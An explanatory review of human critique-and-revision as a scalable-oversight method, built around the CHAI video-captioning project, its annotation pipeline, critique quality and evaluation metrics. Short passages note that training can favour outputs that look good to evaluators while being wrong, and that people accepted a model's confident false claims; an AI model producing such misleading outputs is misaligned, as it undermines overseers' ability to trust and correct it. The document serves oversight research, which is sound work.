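# Human critique and revision of AI drafts: how it works, what it costs and what it can oversee

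## What problem is critique-and-revision meant to solve?

Critique-and-revision lets people correct an AI model's work without rewriting it themselves. The model produces a draft. A trained person compares the draft with the source material and explains in a critique what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then rewrites the draft to follow the critique. The fullest test so far is CHAI (Critique-based Human-AI Oversight), a video-captioning project at Carnegie Mellon University.

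### Why correct examples are hard to get

Developers train language models partly on examples of good output for the model to imitate and judgements about which of two outputs is better, both supplied by people. Supplying these takes little effort when the output is a label or a single sentence, but much more when it is long and detailed. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind CHAI, estimates that describing a five-second video clip properly can take hundreds of words and more than ten minutes.

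The quality of human-written video captions is uneven. In the existing caption collections that Cen and colleagues examined, writers made typos, told events out of order and misused film terms, such as writing "zoom" when the camera had moved forward. Models avoid most of these writing faults but make factual errors, such as confusing left and right, describing objects that are not in the clip, or calling a moving camera static. A developer therefore can't get captions that are both well written and accurate from either source alone.

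Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators do not check outputs closely, training may favour answers that look good to them but are wrong in ways they tend to miss. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), notes that close checking can be difficult, as when an evaluator has to find all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long essay.

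### Too expensive to judge, or too hard

Scalable oversight refers to ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too long, too expensive or too hard for them to judge unaided. The term covers two problems, people's limited time and their limited ability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the first. A user who spent a few hours inspecting a cleaning robot's work could say how good it was, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so developers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

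Outputs that take a lot of expert time to judge need a different remedy from outputs that are too difficult for the expert to judge. An expert with enough time reaches the right verdict on the first kind, so a method helps if it lets the expert judge more outputs in the same time. More time may not help with the second kind. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, observe that much research addresses outputs too difficult for any human to judge. They work on cases where people could judge the outputs, but only a few are qualified, each judgement takes too long, or the model produces too many outputs.

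That case is already pressing, because AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies' own reports, collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In the leading open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, code output rose while human review comments per line fell. They expect AI to produce too much for humans to oversee long before its output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Checking only a sample would reduce the work, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that, while a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case, it can miss rare, serious failures.

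Critique-and-revision is mainly meant for work that people can judge but that takes a lot of labor, because whoever writes the critique has to be able to see the fault. For example, a filmmaker can easily tell a zoom from a moving camera, but it is laborious to do so for 4,000 videos, roughly the number in the CHAI collection.

### Four ways to divide the work

In an invented example, a five-second clip shows a woman in a red coat walking a dog along a beach and waving with her left hand. The camera moves forward behind her, and at the end a boy runs past. A model drafts this caption: "A woman in a red coat walks a dog along a beach and waves with her right hand while the camera zooms in." The hand and the camera movement are wrong, and the boy is missing.

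The person watches the clip in all four workflows below. The rest of the job differs.

| Workflow | What the person reads | What the person writes | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | No draft | The whole caption | One caption |
| Accepting or rejecting | The draft | "Reject" | The draft and a verdict |
| Direct editing | The draft | "Left" over "right", "moves forward" over "zooms in", and a new clause about the boy | The draft and the corrected caption |
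| Critique-and-revision | The draft, then the revision | "She waves with her left hand, not her right. The camera moves forward; it does not zoom. Add the boy who runs past at the end." | The draft, the critique and the revision |

Rejection is the quickest of these but gives a developer the least information. The developer learns that something in the caption is wrong, but not what, and still lacks a correct caption for the clip. Direct editing produces a correct caption and a pair of texts in which the second is better than the first, but it doesn't record the reasons for the changes. Someone who later sees that "zooms in" became "moves forward" cannot tell whether the editor was correcting a fact or preferred the phrase. A critique keeps the reason next to the change, and developers can use critiques to train models, including models that write critiques.

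To get this fuller record, the person gives up control of the wording and has to read the revision, since the model may misapply the critique or introduce a new mistake. For a one-word slip, it may well be quicker to type the word than to explain it. One advantage of writing from scratch over the other three workflows is that no draft influences what the person notices.

### Is checking easier than producing?

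Starting from a draft saves effort only if checking and correcting a caption is easier for a person than writing one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state the general idea as an assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes "is easier than producing the correct behavior". They say "easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to computer scientists' formal measures of difficulty.

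The assumption that checking is easier than producing is attractive because it fits familiar cases. A sudoku, Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. The usual explanation is that solving requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. The extra work in producing an answer is therefore the search, and whether some cleverer procedure can always avoid it is the P versus NP question in theoretical computer science. Prose has no exact test. In such cases, the same paper adds, the checker has only an approximate sense of quality, so choosing by it improves the output on average but guarantees nothing about any single case.

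Sudoku is also a convenient example, because an easily checked answer is part of what makes it a good puzzle. Some other tasks are harder to check than to do. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Leike and colleagues give a simpler exception, the yes-or-no question, where someone checking a bare "yes" has only the question to work from. They argue that checking becomes easier than answering again when the answer must include an explanation, which is typically easier to assess than to write.

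Measurements of whether AI models are better at checking answers than producing them are mixed. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, researchers had three models check their own solutions step by step and compared the results with human marking. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. This comparison somewhat favors checking, because a model choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" will sometimes be right by luck, while a model solving the problem rarely will. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews a study in which a model showed no gap between answering factual questions and checking the answers, although the review does not conclude that the gap is absent for facts in general. It also describes a study that documented cases in which models were better at producing than at checking.

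None of this settles whether checking a caption is easier than writing one. Some checks are quick. To test "waves with her right hand", a person looks at one moment of the clip. Noticing that the caption leaves out the boy takes more work, because to be sure nothing is missing, the person has to go through the whole clip with everything a caption should contain in mind. That is a good part of the work of writing one. Checkers can also go faster if they are allowed to miss one error in ten than if they must find them all. Their knowledge matters too, since someone who does not know what a zoom is will quickly and wrongly approve the draft. Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the task, the checker and the tolerance for error, and somebody has to measure it each time.

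### Where the method came from

The oldest ancestor of critique-and-revision is post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's translation by hand. Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, judged accurate, fully automatic translation out of reach for the foreseeable future and proposed partnerships between people and machines. His "post-editor" would know only the language of the finished text, choose among the machine's alternatives and smooth the style. He expected this to take a fraction of the time a bilingual expert would need. Bar-Hillel (1953), in *Machine Translation*, added a practical motive, which was that English-speaking chemists were much easier to find than chemists who also read Russian. But when a Georgetown University project tried post-editing in 1962, the work took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more, according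 to ALPAC (1966), a committee that reviewed machine translation for the US government. Practical use began in the 1980s, according to O’Brien, in *Post-editing*, and by then the job had changed. O’Brien's post-editor is typically a trained translator who compares the machine's version with the original, whereas Bar-Hillel's could not read the original and so could polish a mistranslation without noticing it.

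Post-editors change the text themselves. Large language models made it possible to write instructions for a model to carry out instead. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) is an early, clear example. The researchers had a model summarise 100 Reddit posts and wrote feedback on each summary. The model then generated 20 rewrites per summary, software picked the rewrite most similar to the feedback, and the researchers trained a model on the chosen rewrites. They reasoned that each comparison between two outputs conveys little information, while a written comment can describe how to improve the text. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, against 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. This result is encouraging but small, since the test used 100 posts and each figure has a standard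 error of five points. The approach also needed a model able to follow the feedback. On a toy task of deleting named words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.7%.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI collected human-written critiques and revisions in the same year, but their aim was to train models to write critiques that would help people find flaws. This approach also assumes that judging a critique is easier than finding flaws unaided, much as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. Readers given such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Summaries are not hard to judge, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that a person can evaluate one in only about ten minutes.

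Bowman and colleagues asked how anyone could test oversight of a system with more knowledge than its supervisor. Following a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, they used "sandwiching", in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. In a simplified first trial, participants chatted with a model while answering multiple-choice questions. On specialist exam questions, they averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model, whose best score by itself was 66%. On questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer, they averaged 49% alone and 77% with the model, whose best score by itself was 67%. Bowman and colleagues interpreted these results cautiously. Existing answer keys stood in for the experts,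 participants saw the correct answer after each question, the analysis left out one unusually strong participant from each group of five, and people sometimes accepted the model's confident false claims. CHAI differs from sandwiching because its annotators are themselves the trained experts. It can therefore test whether experts get more done in the same time, but not whether people can correct a model that detects things they miss.

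### What the evidence has to show

The first question is whether the model's revision fixes what the critique names without making something else worse, and how many rounds of critique it takes. A fair comparison with writing from scratch and with direct editing has to include the hours spent training annotators, rereading revisions and having a second person review the work. It also has to hold accuracy constant, since a checker can save time by missing errors. We also need to know which errors people miss because the draft reads well, and whether any of this carries over to code, research or long documents, where faults may be much harder to see.

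## How does a draft become a finished caption?

Lin (2026), in *Scalable Oversight Across Generative Visual AI*, a doctoral thesis by one of the CHAI researchers, sums up the method as experts critiquing drafts instead of writing from scratch. That is accurate but leaves out two stages of human work. People label each clip before a model drafts anything, and a second person checks the caption after the annotator has finished with it. The full sequence runs as follows:

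1. People watch the clip and label its primitives, which are defined visual properties such as a camera movement or a shot size.
2. A program turns the labels into written instructions for a model that can process video.
3. The model drafts a caption.
4. An annotator compares the draft with the clip and writes a critique.
5. A model revises the draft to follow the critique.
6. The annotator reads the revision and rewrites the critique if anything is still wrong, until the caption is accurate.
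7. A reviewer approves the work, or rejects it and redoes it. The annotator may appeal.

Cen and colleagues justify this division of labour on their project page, arguing that language models already write better than most people but that people are better at spotting visual errors. Every clip gets five captions, each on a different aspect, and for each caption the team repeats every step that follows the labelling.

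### What the specification settles

In CHAI, annotators judge a draft against the specification, a set of written rules about what a caption must contain and what its terms mean. Cen and colleagues developed it over a year with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other video professionals. They asked these professionals to describe a wide range of videos and grouped the details that came up unprompted into five aspects. The table applies these aspects to the invented beach clip from the previous section, with a few details added.

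| Aspect | What the caption covers | In the beach clip | Average length in CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is in the clip, and what they look like | A woman in a red coat, a dog and a boy | 93 words |
| Scene | Setting, time of day, point of view, and any text or graphics over the picture | An empty beach in daylight | 97 words |
| Motion | What the subjects do, in order | The woman walks the dog and waves with her left hand, then the boy runs past | 54 words |
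| Spatial | Shot size, position in the frame, and distance from the camera | The woman is in the centre of the frame, and the boy enters on the right | 117 words |
| Camera | Playback speed, lens, height, angle, focus and movement | The camera moves forward behind the woman | 45 words |

The five aspects contain more than 200 primitives, each with a definition, video examples and rules for difficult cases. These prevent confusion over terms such as "bird's-eye view", which untrained caption writers use for any picture taken from high up. In the specification, the term refers to a camera angle, looking straight down. Height is a separate property with seven levels, from underwater to aerial. A shot looking straight down at a chessboard from ordinary eye level is therefore a bird's-eye view, but an aerial drone shot of the horizon from far above a city is not.

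People also easily confuse a zoom with a dolly in, because both make the subject larger. In a zoom, the lens changes its focal length while the camera stays where it is. In a dolly in, the camera moves forward, which changes the perspective because nearby things grow faster than distant ones. A dolly zoom combines the two in opposite directions, such as moving the camera forward while zooming out. One untrained worker who didn't know the term described it as a "weird warping effect".

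People evidently needed more than definitions to label consistently. For *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video* (2025), an earlier project by several of the same researchers, 20 participants first labelled 30 videos using the definitions. The researchers then wrote detailed guidelines for each primitive, with examples of what counts, what doesn't, and borderline cases.

The specification also limits what goes into a caption. Writers describe only what they can see, ignore the soundtrack and leave out judgements such as "inspiring". If a clip has no main subject, they say so and explain what kind of shot it is. If the camera in a video game swings about at random, one sentence saying so is better than a list of every turn.

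### Why labelling comes before drafting

The labellers work on a separate platform, which has its own quality checks. They concentrate on important properties that are easy to miss when writing, such as a slight camera shake, a shift in focus or a subtitle. For properties like shot size and focus, they record the value at the start and end of the shot to capture any change.

A program then assembles a different prompt for each clip. For the subject prompt, for example, it starts with standard instructions and adds others based on the labels. If the labellers marked the clip as scenery, the program adds an instruction for the model to name the kind of scenery and briefly explain why there is no main subject. If a subject comes into view partway through, the program adds an instruction to say whether this happens because the subject moves or because the camera does.

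The camera prompt relies on the labels most heavily. The program writes them out as English sentences, such as one stating that the camera starts at eye level and rises to an overhead position. The researchers instruct the model to use this information directly and not to infer anything the labels leave out, so the model mostly has to turn a list of facts into a readable paragraph. In the beach clip, the labellers would have marked the camera as moving forward, so the model would have been unlikely to write "zooms in". It could still have chosen the wrong hand, because no label in the published code records which hand a person waves with.

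Labelling first makes people commit to some of the facts before the model writes any prose. This should reduce anchoring, the influence of a draft on its reader's judgement. For example, someone who has just read a confident sentence about a static camera may overlook a slight movement. Cen and colleagues instead justify the separate platform as a way to lighten annotators' mental load, and they did not test its effect on anchoring. Any protection would also be partial, because it covers only the labelled properties and the annotator who reads the draft may not be the person who labelled the clip.

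Wrong labels are a separate problem because the model is instructed to treat labels as correct. Annotators who notice a wrong label are supposed to report it and correct it on the labelling platform, as well as deal with the caption.

The draft is already partly human work, and the human share varies by aspect. On a five-point scale, people rated the camera drafts 4.4 on average, the spatial drafts 3.3 and the other drafts 3.7 or 3.8. Cen and colleagues found that models working without labels struggle particularly with camera work. The labels probably turned one of the models' weakest aspects into their strongest, though the paper does not compare ratings of drafts made with and without labels.

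In one of the paper's main comparisons, the researchers rated a set of their own drafts, marked "without human", at an average of 3.9 out of 5 overall. Captions that untrained workers wrote from scratch averaged 3.2. "Without human" means only that nobody had critiqued the drafts yet. Gemini-2.5-Pro or Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote them from expert labels, while the untrained workers had only a short instruction to describe the subject, background, motion and camera in detail, so the scores alone don't show that the models are better at writing captions than people.

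### Why subject and scene come first

Annotators finish the subject and scene captions before the model drafts the motion and spatial ones. The program puts the finished subject caption into the motion prompt and the finished subject and scene captions into the spatial prompt. The model has instructions to use these captions as a reference but not to rely on them completely.

The model drafts the motion caption from the corrected subject caption because a description of movement depends on who is in the clip. In one of the paper's examples, a model drafted a subject caption with three skaters for a clip of an ice rink that showed four. The annotator corrected the number and which skater wore what. If the model had drafted the motion caption from the uncorrected version, it would probably have left out one skater's movements or given them to somebody else, and the annotator would have had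 to make much the same correction again.

The arrangement can also spread mistakes, because any mistake left in a finished subject caption goes into the prompts for two more drafts. The camera caption is less exposed because the program builds its prompt from the labels, without inserting the other captions.

### Four men with water balloons

In one published example of how a critique changes a draft, the clip shows four men outdoors with water balloons, and one of the men has a knife. The model's subject caption got the number of men and most of their hair and clothing right, but it was badly wrong about who was holding what.

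| Man | In the model's draft | The annotator's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dark curly hair and beard | Holds a red balloon and a blue one | Holds only a red one |
| Short brown hair and glasses | Stands to the first man's right | Stands to his left |
| | Receives the first man's balloons | Holds a purple balloon |
| | Has a light blue stripe on his shorts | Has a light-coloured logo there, not a stripe |
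| In the middle | Throws an orange balloon and a blue one that somebody passed to him | Nobody passes him a blue balloon |
| Backward red cap | Holds a knife in his right hand | Holds it with both hands |
| | Holds a red balloon in his left hand and pops it | Holds no balloon, and pops the red one that the first man throws |

The model made all of these changes and left almost everything else unchanged. For the final correction, it copied the annotator's sentence almost word for word and added the spray of water from the draft. The annotator did not have to decide where to put the new facts or how to join them to the old text.

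This was a heavier correction than usual. The critique runs to nearly 140 words, while the average critique of a subject caption is 48.

The revised caption is still confusing about where the men are. It puts the curly-haired man "on the far left" and the man with glasses "to his left". If both phrases refer to the picture, they contradict each other, because nobody can be further left than the man on the far left. They are compatible only if "his left" means the curly-haired man's own left, which would be the right-hand side of the picture if he is facing the camera. Cen and colleagues warn about this confusion elsewhere in the paper.

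The annotator asked the model to change "right" to "left", and the model did so without changing an earlier phrase that now appeared to conflict with it. Annotators therefore have to consider how a correction affects the rest of the caption and then reread the whole revision, because checking only the points in the critique would not have caught this problem.

### From revision to approval

One round of critique and revision is usually enough, but the written rules give two reasons why a revision may still be wrong. The model, which the rules identify as ChatGPT, may have ignored part of the critique, in which case the annotator corrects only what it ignored. Or the annotator may have overlooked a mistake in the draft, and then has to start again with a more thorough critique.

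If the annotator fixed the text directly instead of starting again, the critique would no longer explain the whole difference between the draft and the final caption. Under the rules, annotators also skip the critique for some drafts. When a model writes about the "first frame" or "second frame" instead of describing the video as a whole, the annotator changes the prompt and generates a new draft.

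Under the rules, annotators should not add remarks about a scene's mood or effect, but they may keep such remarks from the draft if they seem accurate. One finished caption of a diver still ends with the draft's praise for his athletic form and the precision of his dive. This exception fits poorly with a specification meant to exclude subjective description, and it means that the draft influences the final caption even when the annotator has noticed nothing wrong.

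Once the annotator is satisfied, a reviewer examines the critique and the final caption. Reviewers are promoted annotators with strong records. They either approve the work or reject it and redo it through the same process of critique and revision. Annotators can see the corrections and may ask for a regrade by emailing the reviewer and a manager. The managers, who are the paper's authors, also check samples of the reviewers' work. Because reviewers earn more when they find mistakes, the right to appeal gives annotators some protection against wrong corrections.

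This second check is useful but not independent. The reviewer sees the annotator's critique and a polished caption, so fluent wording that misled the annotator may also mislead the reviewer.

### Editing the caption by hand

Other captioning projects have people edit the model's text directly. For PE-Video, a collection described in *Perception Encoder* (2025), 200 annotators edited model-written captions for about 120,000 videos, with instructions to remove invented details, correct inaccurate words, cut repetition and add missing actions. In a clip of somebody baking, the editor deleted a spoon that the model had invented, changed "a cake" to "a chocolate cake", and added that the person scraped the mixture into the pan with a spatula. After the researchers trained their captioning model on 265,000 videos with captions edited in this way, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 52% to 71%.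 But Cen and colleagues found frequent errors in a sample of PE-Video, including "siting" for "sitting" and a left hand described as a right. Having a model rewrite the text would probably have fixed the spelling but not the mistaken hand, which needed a more careful check. PE-Video's short instructions and apparent lack of a review stage may have contributed to the errors as much as the choice of direct editing did.

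*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured form of direct editing, used for CaptionBench, a comparison of six captioning models. Annotators accepted or rejected each caption, tagged the errors in rejected ones from a fixed list, and rewrote the text while keeping whatever was accurate. A second person then checked the work. The corrected overviews kept a median of 93.5% of the draft's words, so editing by hand, like the water-balloon revision, left most of the model's text in place. The tags make errors easy to count and record part of the reason for each change, though a tag such as "factual error" does not identify which fact was wrong. Another difference is that the models in PE-Video and CaptionBench had no expert labels, so the editors had to catch any mistakes about the camera themselves.

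## What makes a critique useful?

To guide a revision, a critique has to make true points, cover every error in the draft and include a fix for each one. Cen and colleagues call these properties precision, recall and constructiveness. Precision is the share of the critique's points that are true, and recall is the share of the draft's errors that it covers. If a draft has four errors and a critique makes three points, two of which correctly identify errors, its precision is two-thirds and its recall is a half. A point is constructive if somebody who has not seen the clip could make the correction from the critique alone.

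A one-sentence critique can correct both the wrong hand and the mistaken zoom in the draft for the beach clip. The table shows three ways to make that critique less useful.

| Version | Critique | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "She waves with her left hand, not her right, and the camera moves forward instead of zooming." | Both errors disappear |
| Inaccurate | "She waves with both hands, not just her right, and the camera moves forward instead of zooming." | A new error replaces an old one |
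| Incomplete | "She waves with her left hand, not her right." | The zoom stays in the caption |
| Non-constructive | "She is not waving with her right hand, and the camera does not zoom." | The model has to guess what the camera does |

The last version is still somewhat helpful. Ruling out the right hand more or less leaves only the left, but if a camera isn't zooming, it could be moving forward, turning or standing still.

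Measuring precision and recall requires a way to count points, and people often put several in one sentence. *EnGRICH* (2026) has a language model split a critique into single claims before matching them by meaning. It instructs the model to keep vague praise and unsupported assertions. Dropping these would make a critique look more precise than it was.

Feedback on stories needs other qualities. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), five people each rated 600 pieces of feedback. They found feedback most constructive when it was easy to act on and dealt with the story's most serious problem. Being specific was not enough. One system's feedback averaged 4.81 for specificity but 3.70 for how easy it was to act on. The raters agreed only weakly, so these averages are rough. Caption annotators have less need to set priorities, because CHAI requires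 them to get every error fixed.

### Repairing the draft through the critique

CHAI annotators normally correct a revision by rewriting the critique, so they tend to notice faults in the critique. A false point adds a new mistake to the caption, and a complaint without a fix leaves the correction up to the model. An error the critique misses stays in the revision, where the annotator has a second chance to notice it. Cen and colleagues argue that the workflow therefore enforces all three properties.

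The argument is most convincing for constructiveness. An annotator who misunderstands the clip can make a false point in the critique and then approve a revision that repeats it. An annotator who overlooks an error in the draft may overlook it again in the revision. The workflow is better at catching badly written critiques than misunderstandings of the clip, which is one reason to have a reviewer.

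It also matters that the model makes only the changes requested in the critique. If it fixes other errors too, an incomplete critique can still lead to a good caption, and the annotator has no reason to improve the critique. One of the prompts in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) guards against this by forbidding the model to make any change not explicitly requested in the critique.

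Editors don't always follow the feedback either. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators to write feedback on chatbot responses and edit them. Three to five people commented on each response, and different people did the editing. At first, editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Those edits shortened the responses by an average of 122 characters, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by about 33. The researchers think this is probably because deleting text is easier than writing it.

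### Critiques that leave out the fix

Cen and colleagues counted the non-constructive critiques in three earlier datasets. Two came from OpenAI's work on summaries and on answers to questions about a text. The third came from *MM-RLHF* (2025), a collection of human judgements on the output of models that handle images and video. They had ChatGPT classify each critique by whether an editor could use it to improve the answer without going back to the source material. They then checked about 200 classifications per dataset by hand and estimated ChatGPT's accuracy at roughly 95% or more.

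| Task | Size of the set | Non-constructive critiques |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries on a topic | 1,728 | 47% |
| OpenAI, questions about a text | 1,851 | 49% |
| MM-RLHF, questions about videos | 8,751, of which 58% had a critique | 90% of the critiques |

Some of these critiques would help almost nobody. One annotator responded to a summary of a story's protagonist with "Describe him more", and another marked an answer about the colours of a Christmas tree as a "green description error". Others fail the test only because it assumes that the editor doesn't have the source. For example, one annotator asked for a summary to include the African Union's response to some remarks by Donald Trump. The critique did not describe the response, but anyone with the article could look it up. OpenAI collected critiques partly to help evaluators notice flaws, and those evaluators had the text, so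 the 47% figure doesn't mean that almost half of the critiques were useless for their original purpose. The count also leaves out CHAI's own critiques, so it does not measure how much better they are.

Cen and colleagues say the numbers are high because annotators on the earlier projects only had to criticise the output, not correct it. This isn't entirely right for OpenAI. Saunders and colleagues report that during part of the project, labelers wrote an improved answer to go with each critique. But because they wrote it themselves, they could add a missing fact to the new answer without mentioning it in the critique. The pressure to be constructive probably comes from having somebody else, or a model, revise the output using only the critique.

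### Training a model on damaged critiques

Cen and colleagues also tested whether the quality of critiques affects a model trained on them. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can process video. The CHAI collection contains about 20,000 sets of a draft, a critique and a finished caption. The researchers kept 5,000 sets for testing and used the rest for training. They tested three skills:

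- **Caption:** The model describes a clip. The score is BLEU-4, which measures how many words and short phrases the description shares with CHAI's finished caption.
- **Reward:** The model scores a draft and its finished caption. It is right if the finished caption scores higher, so guessing would give 50%. Developers can use such scores to reward other models during training.
- **Critique:** The model writes a critique of a caption. The score is the BLEU-4 overlap with the human critique.

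The researchers had language models rewrite the human critiques to make them faulty. The inaccurate version added a false point or replaced a true detail with a plausible false one, for example by changing "the man is wearing black, not white" to "blue, not white". The incomplete version left out one correction. The non-constructive version kept the complaint but removed the fix, leaving "the man is not wearing white".

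The researchers also had Gemini-2.5-Pro write critiques from the video and the draft, and then from the draft alone, with instructions to imagine the video. They compared the annotators' critiques before and after review.

| Critiques used for training | Caption | Reward | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, without the clip | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemini, with the clip | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |
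| Human, made inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Human, made incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Human, made non-constructive | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Human, before review | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Human, after review | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |

All three kinds of damage lowered all three scores. False points did the most harm. With them, the model was slightly worse than chance at telling a finished caption from a draft, and not much better than it was with critiques that Gemini had made up without seeing the clip. Removing the fixes did the least harm, but still lowered the caption score by almost five points and the reward score by more than 22. Review by a second person raised the caption score by 3.4 points and the reward score by 16.7.

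The three faults were not fully separated, so some of the damage attributed to missing points or missing fixes may have come from false statements. If a critique made only one point, the model creating the incomplete version replaced it with a false statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits. The same could happen in the non-constructive version when a critique consisted only of suggestions.

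The critique scores were also partly bound to fall, because a model trained on complaints without fixes will tend to leave out fixes too, so its critiques will share fewer words with the complete human critiques used as references.

The reward scores are harder to explain. CHAI's full training includes examples that mark the finished caption as accurate and the flawed draft as inaccurate. If the researchers had damaged only the critiques, those examples should still have taught the model to prefer finished captions. The scores fell to chance, which suggests that something else changed. The researchers may have also used captions revised from the damaged critiques, but their description of the experiment is unclear on this point. Better captions may account for some of the improvement from review too, since reviewers correct captions as well as critiques. Each condition has only one score,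 with no margin of error.

Another of their experiments provides some evidence that a bad critique can be worse than none. The fully trained model judged captions less accurately when it first wrote its own critique. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 72.9% on scene captions, and also fell on the other four aspects. Presumably, mistakes in the critiques led to wrong judgements.

### What critiques add to finished captions

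When Cen and colleagues trained a model only on finished captions, its caption score was 12.0. The score was 18.2 when they trained on captions, critiques and preferences (labels showing that the finished caption is better than the draft). The gain was largest for motion captions, from 7.3 to 17.3, and smallest for camera captions, from 14.9 to 18.3. Two other training methods, which learn from pairs of better and worse texts, showed similar gains, from 9.0 to 15.8 and from 8.8 to 15.7.

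The reward score rose from 50.9 to 89.8 and the critique score from 5.5 to 41.7. These gains are less surprising than the caption gain, because the model trained only on captions had not practised either task. Critiques may not be responsible for all of the caption gain. The fuller training also includes preference labels and three exercises in which the model turns a draft into the finished caption, so it gets more practice at producing the same captions.

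In the ablation with inaccurate critiques, the caption score was 12.1, almost the same as with captions alone. Extra practice was therefore not enough to produce the gain, unless the false critiques cancelled out its benefit. Training on captions and preferences without any critiques would test this more directly.

The trained model also scored far above larger commercial models that had not seen CHAI's data. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 6.2 on captions, GPT-5 scored 5.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 5.1. Some of the gap may reflect wording rather than accuracy, though Cen and colleagues conclude that their model outperforms the others. The reference captions come from the same drafting and revision pipeline as the training data, and they follow CHAI's specification and use its vocabulary. A model trained on about 15,000 captions from that pipeline learns CHAI's wording as well as what to look for.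 Another model might describe a clip just as accurately in different words and score much lower.

The reward test may have a similar weakness. A language model's revisions could leave traces in the wording, and a trained model could learn to recognise them without checking the caption against the clip.

Cen and colleagues also tested their trained model's captions by training a video generator on them, rather than by comparing texts. The model captioned about 150,000 professional video clips, which were then used to train the generator, Wan2.2. Three experts rated how closely the generated videos followed 200 prompts. The average was 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.64 when the untrained version of Qwen had written the captions and 3.23 for the original generator. This suggests that the trained model's captions are more useful, at least for prompts derived from CHAI's own captions, but it does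 not show how much of the improvement came from the critiques.

### Can word overlap measure accuracy?

BLEU-4 measures the fraction of a caption's words that also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four fractions into one score, given here out of 100. The score doesn't distinguish important differences from trivial ones.

Suppose the reference is "A woman in a red coat walks a dog along a beach and waves with her left hand." Changing "left" to "right" makes the caption false but still scores 89, while changing "walks" to "strolls" keeps it true but scores 84. The synonym lowers the score more because it is in the middle of the sentence, where it breaks up more of the short word sequences.

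Cen and colleagues nevertheless found that BLEU-4 agreed well with human ratings. They took drafts that people had rated from 1 to 5 and added captions whose details were all invented by a model, which were automatically rated 1. When they compared captions in pairs, BLEU-4 gave the higher score to the higher-rated caption 95.4% of the time. GPT-4o did so 98.0% of the time when given the reference and the captioning instructions.

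Khedia and colleagues got almost the opposite result on CaptionBench. They checked how often BLEU-4 scored an accepted caption higher than a rejected one. It did so 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected by chance. When they used only human-corrected captions as references, the figure was 47.9%, also indistinguishable from chance. Always choosing the shorter caption did about as well, at 52.4%.

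Both results can be right because the comparisons were very different. Almost any measure can detect a caption in which every detail is invented. Many of the rejected captions in CaptionBench had much smaller faults, and 34.7% of the corrections changed fewer than six words. A caption with one wrong word can easily share more phrases with the reference than an accurate caption that is worded differently.

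The choice of references matters at least as much. CHAI compared each draft with the finished version of that same draft, so the BLEU-4 score was high if an annotator changed little. The human ratings also depended on how much needed changing. A 5 meant no changes, a 4 meant changing roughly one sentence, and a 3 meant changing more than two. BLEU-4 and the ratings therefore measured much the same thing. Khedia and colleagues instead compared each caption with approved captions that started as other models' drafts, so ordinary differences in wording could hide the errors.

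CaptionBench may somewhat understate how well BLEU-4 tracks accuracy. One person judged each caption and a second person checked that judgement, so the study couldn't measure how often independent annotators would agree. Inconsistent judgements would hide a weak relationship between BLEU-4 and accuracy.

The 95.4% figure gives little reason to trust CHAI's training results, because the trained model writes new captions, not earlier versions of the references. Its task is closer to the CaptionBench comparison, although CHAI averages the scores over a large test set, which should even out some chance differences in wording.

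Averages can still favour a model that writes like the references. In CaptionBench, Qwen3.8-27B ranked third of six models on BLEU-4 and last with human reviewers. The references included captions from Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model in the same family. When Khedia and colleagues used captions from three models outside the family as references, Qwen3.8-27B dropped to fourth. CHAI's model is more closely related to its references, because it trained on captions from the same source.

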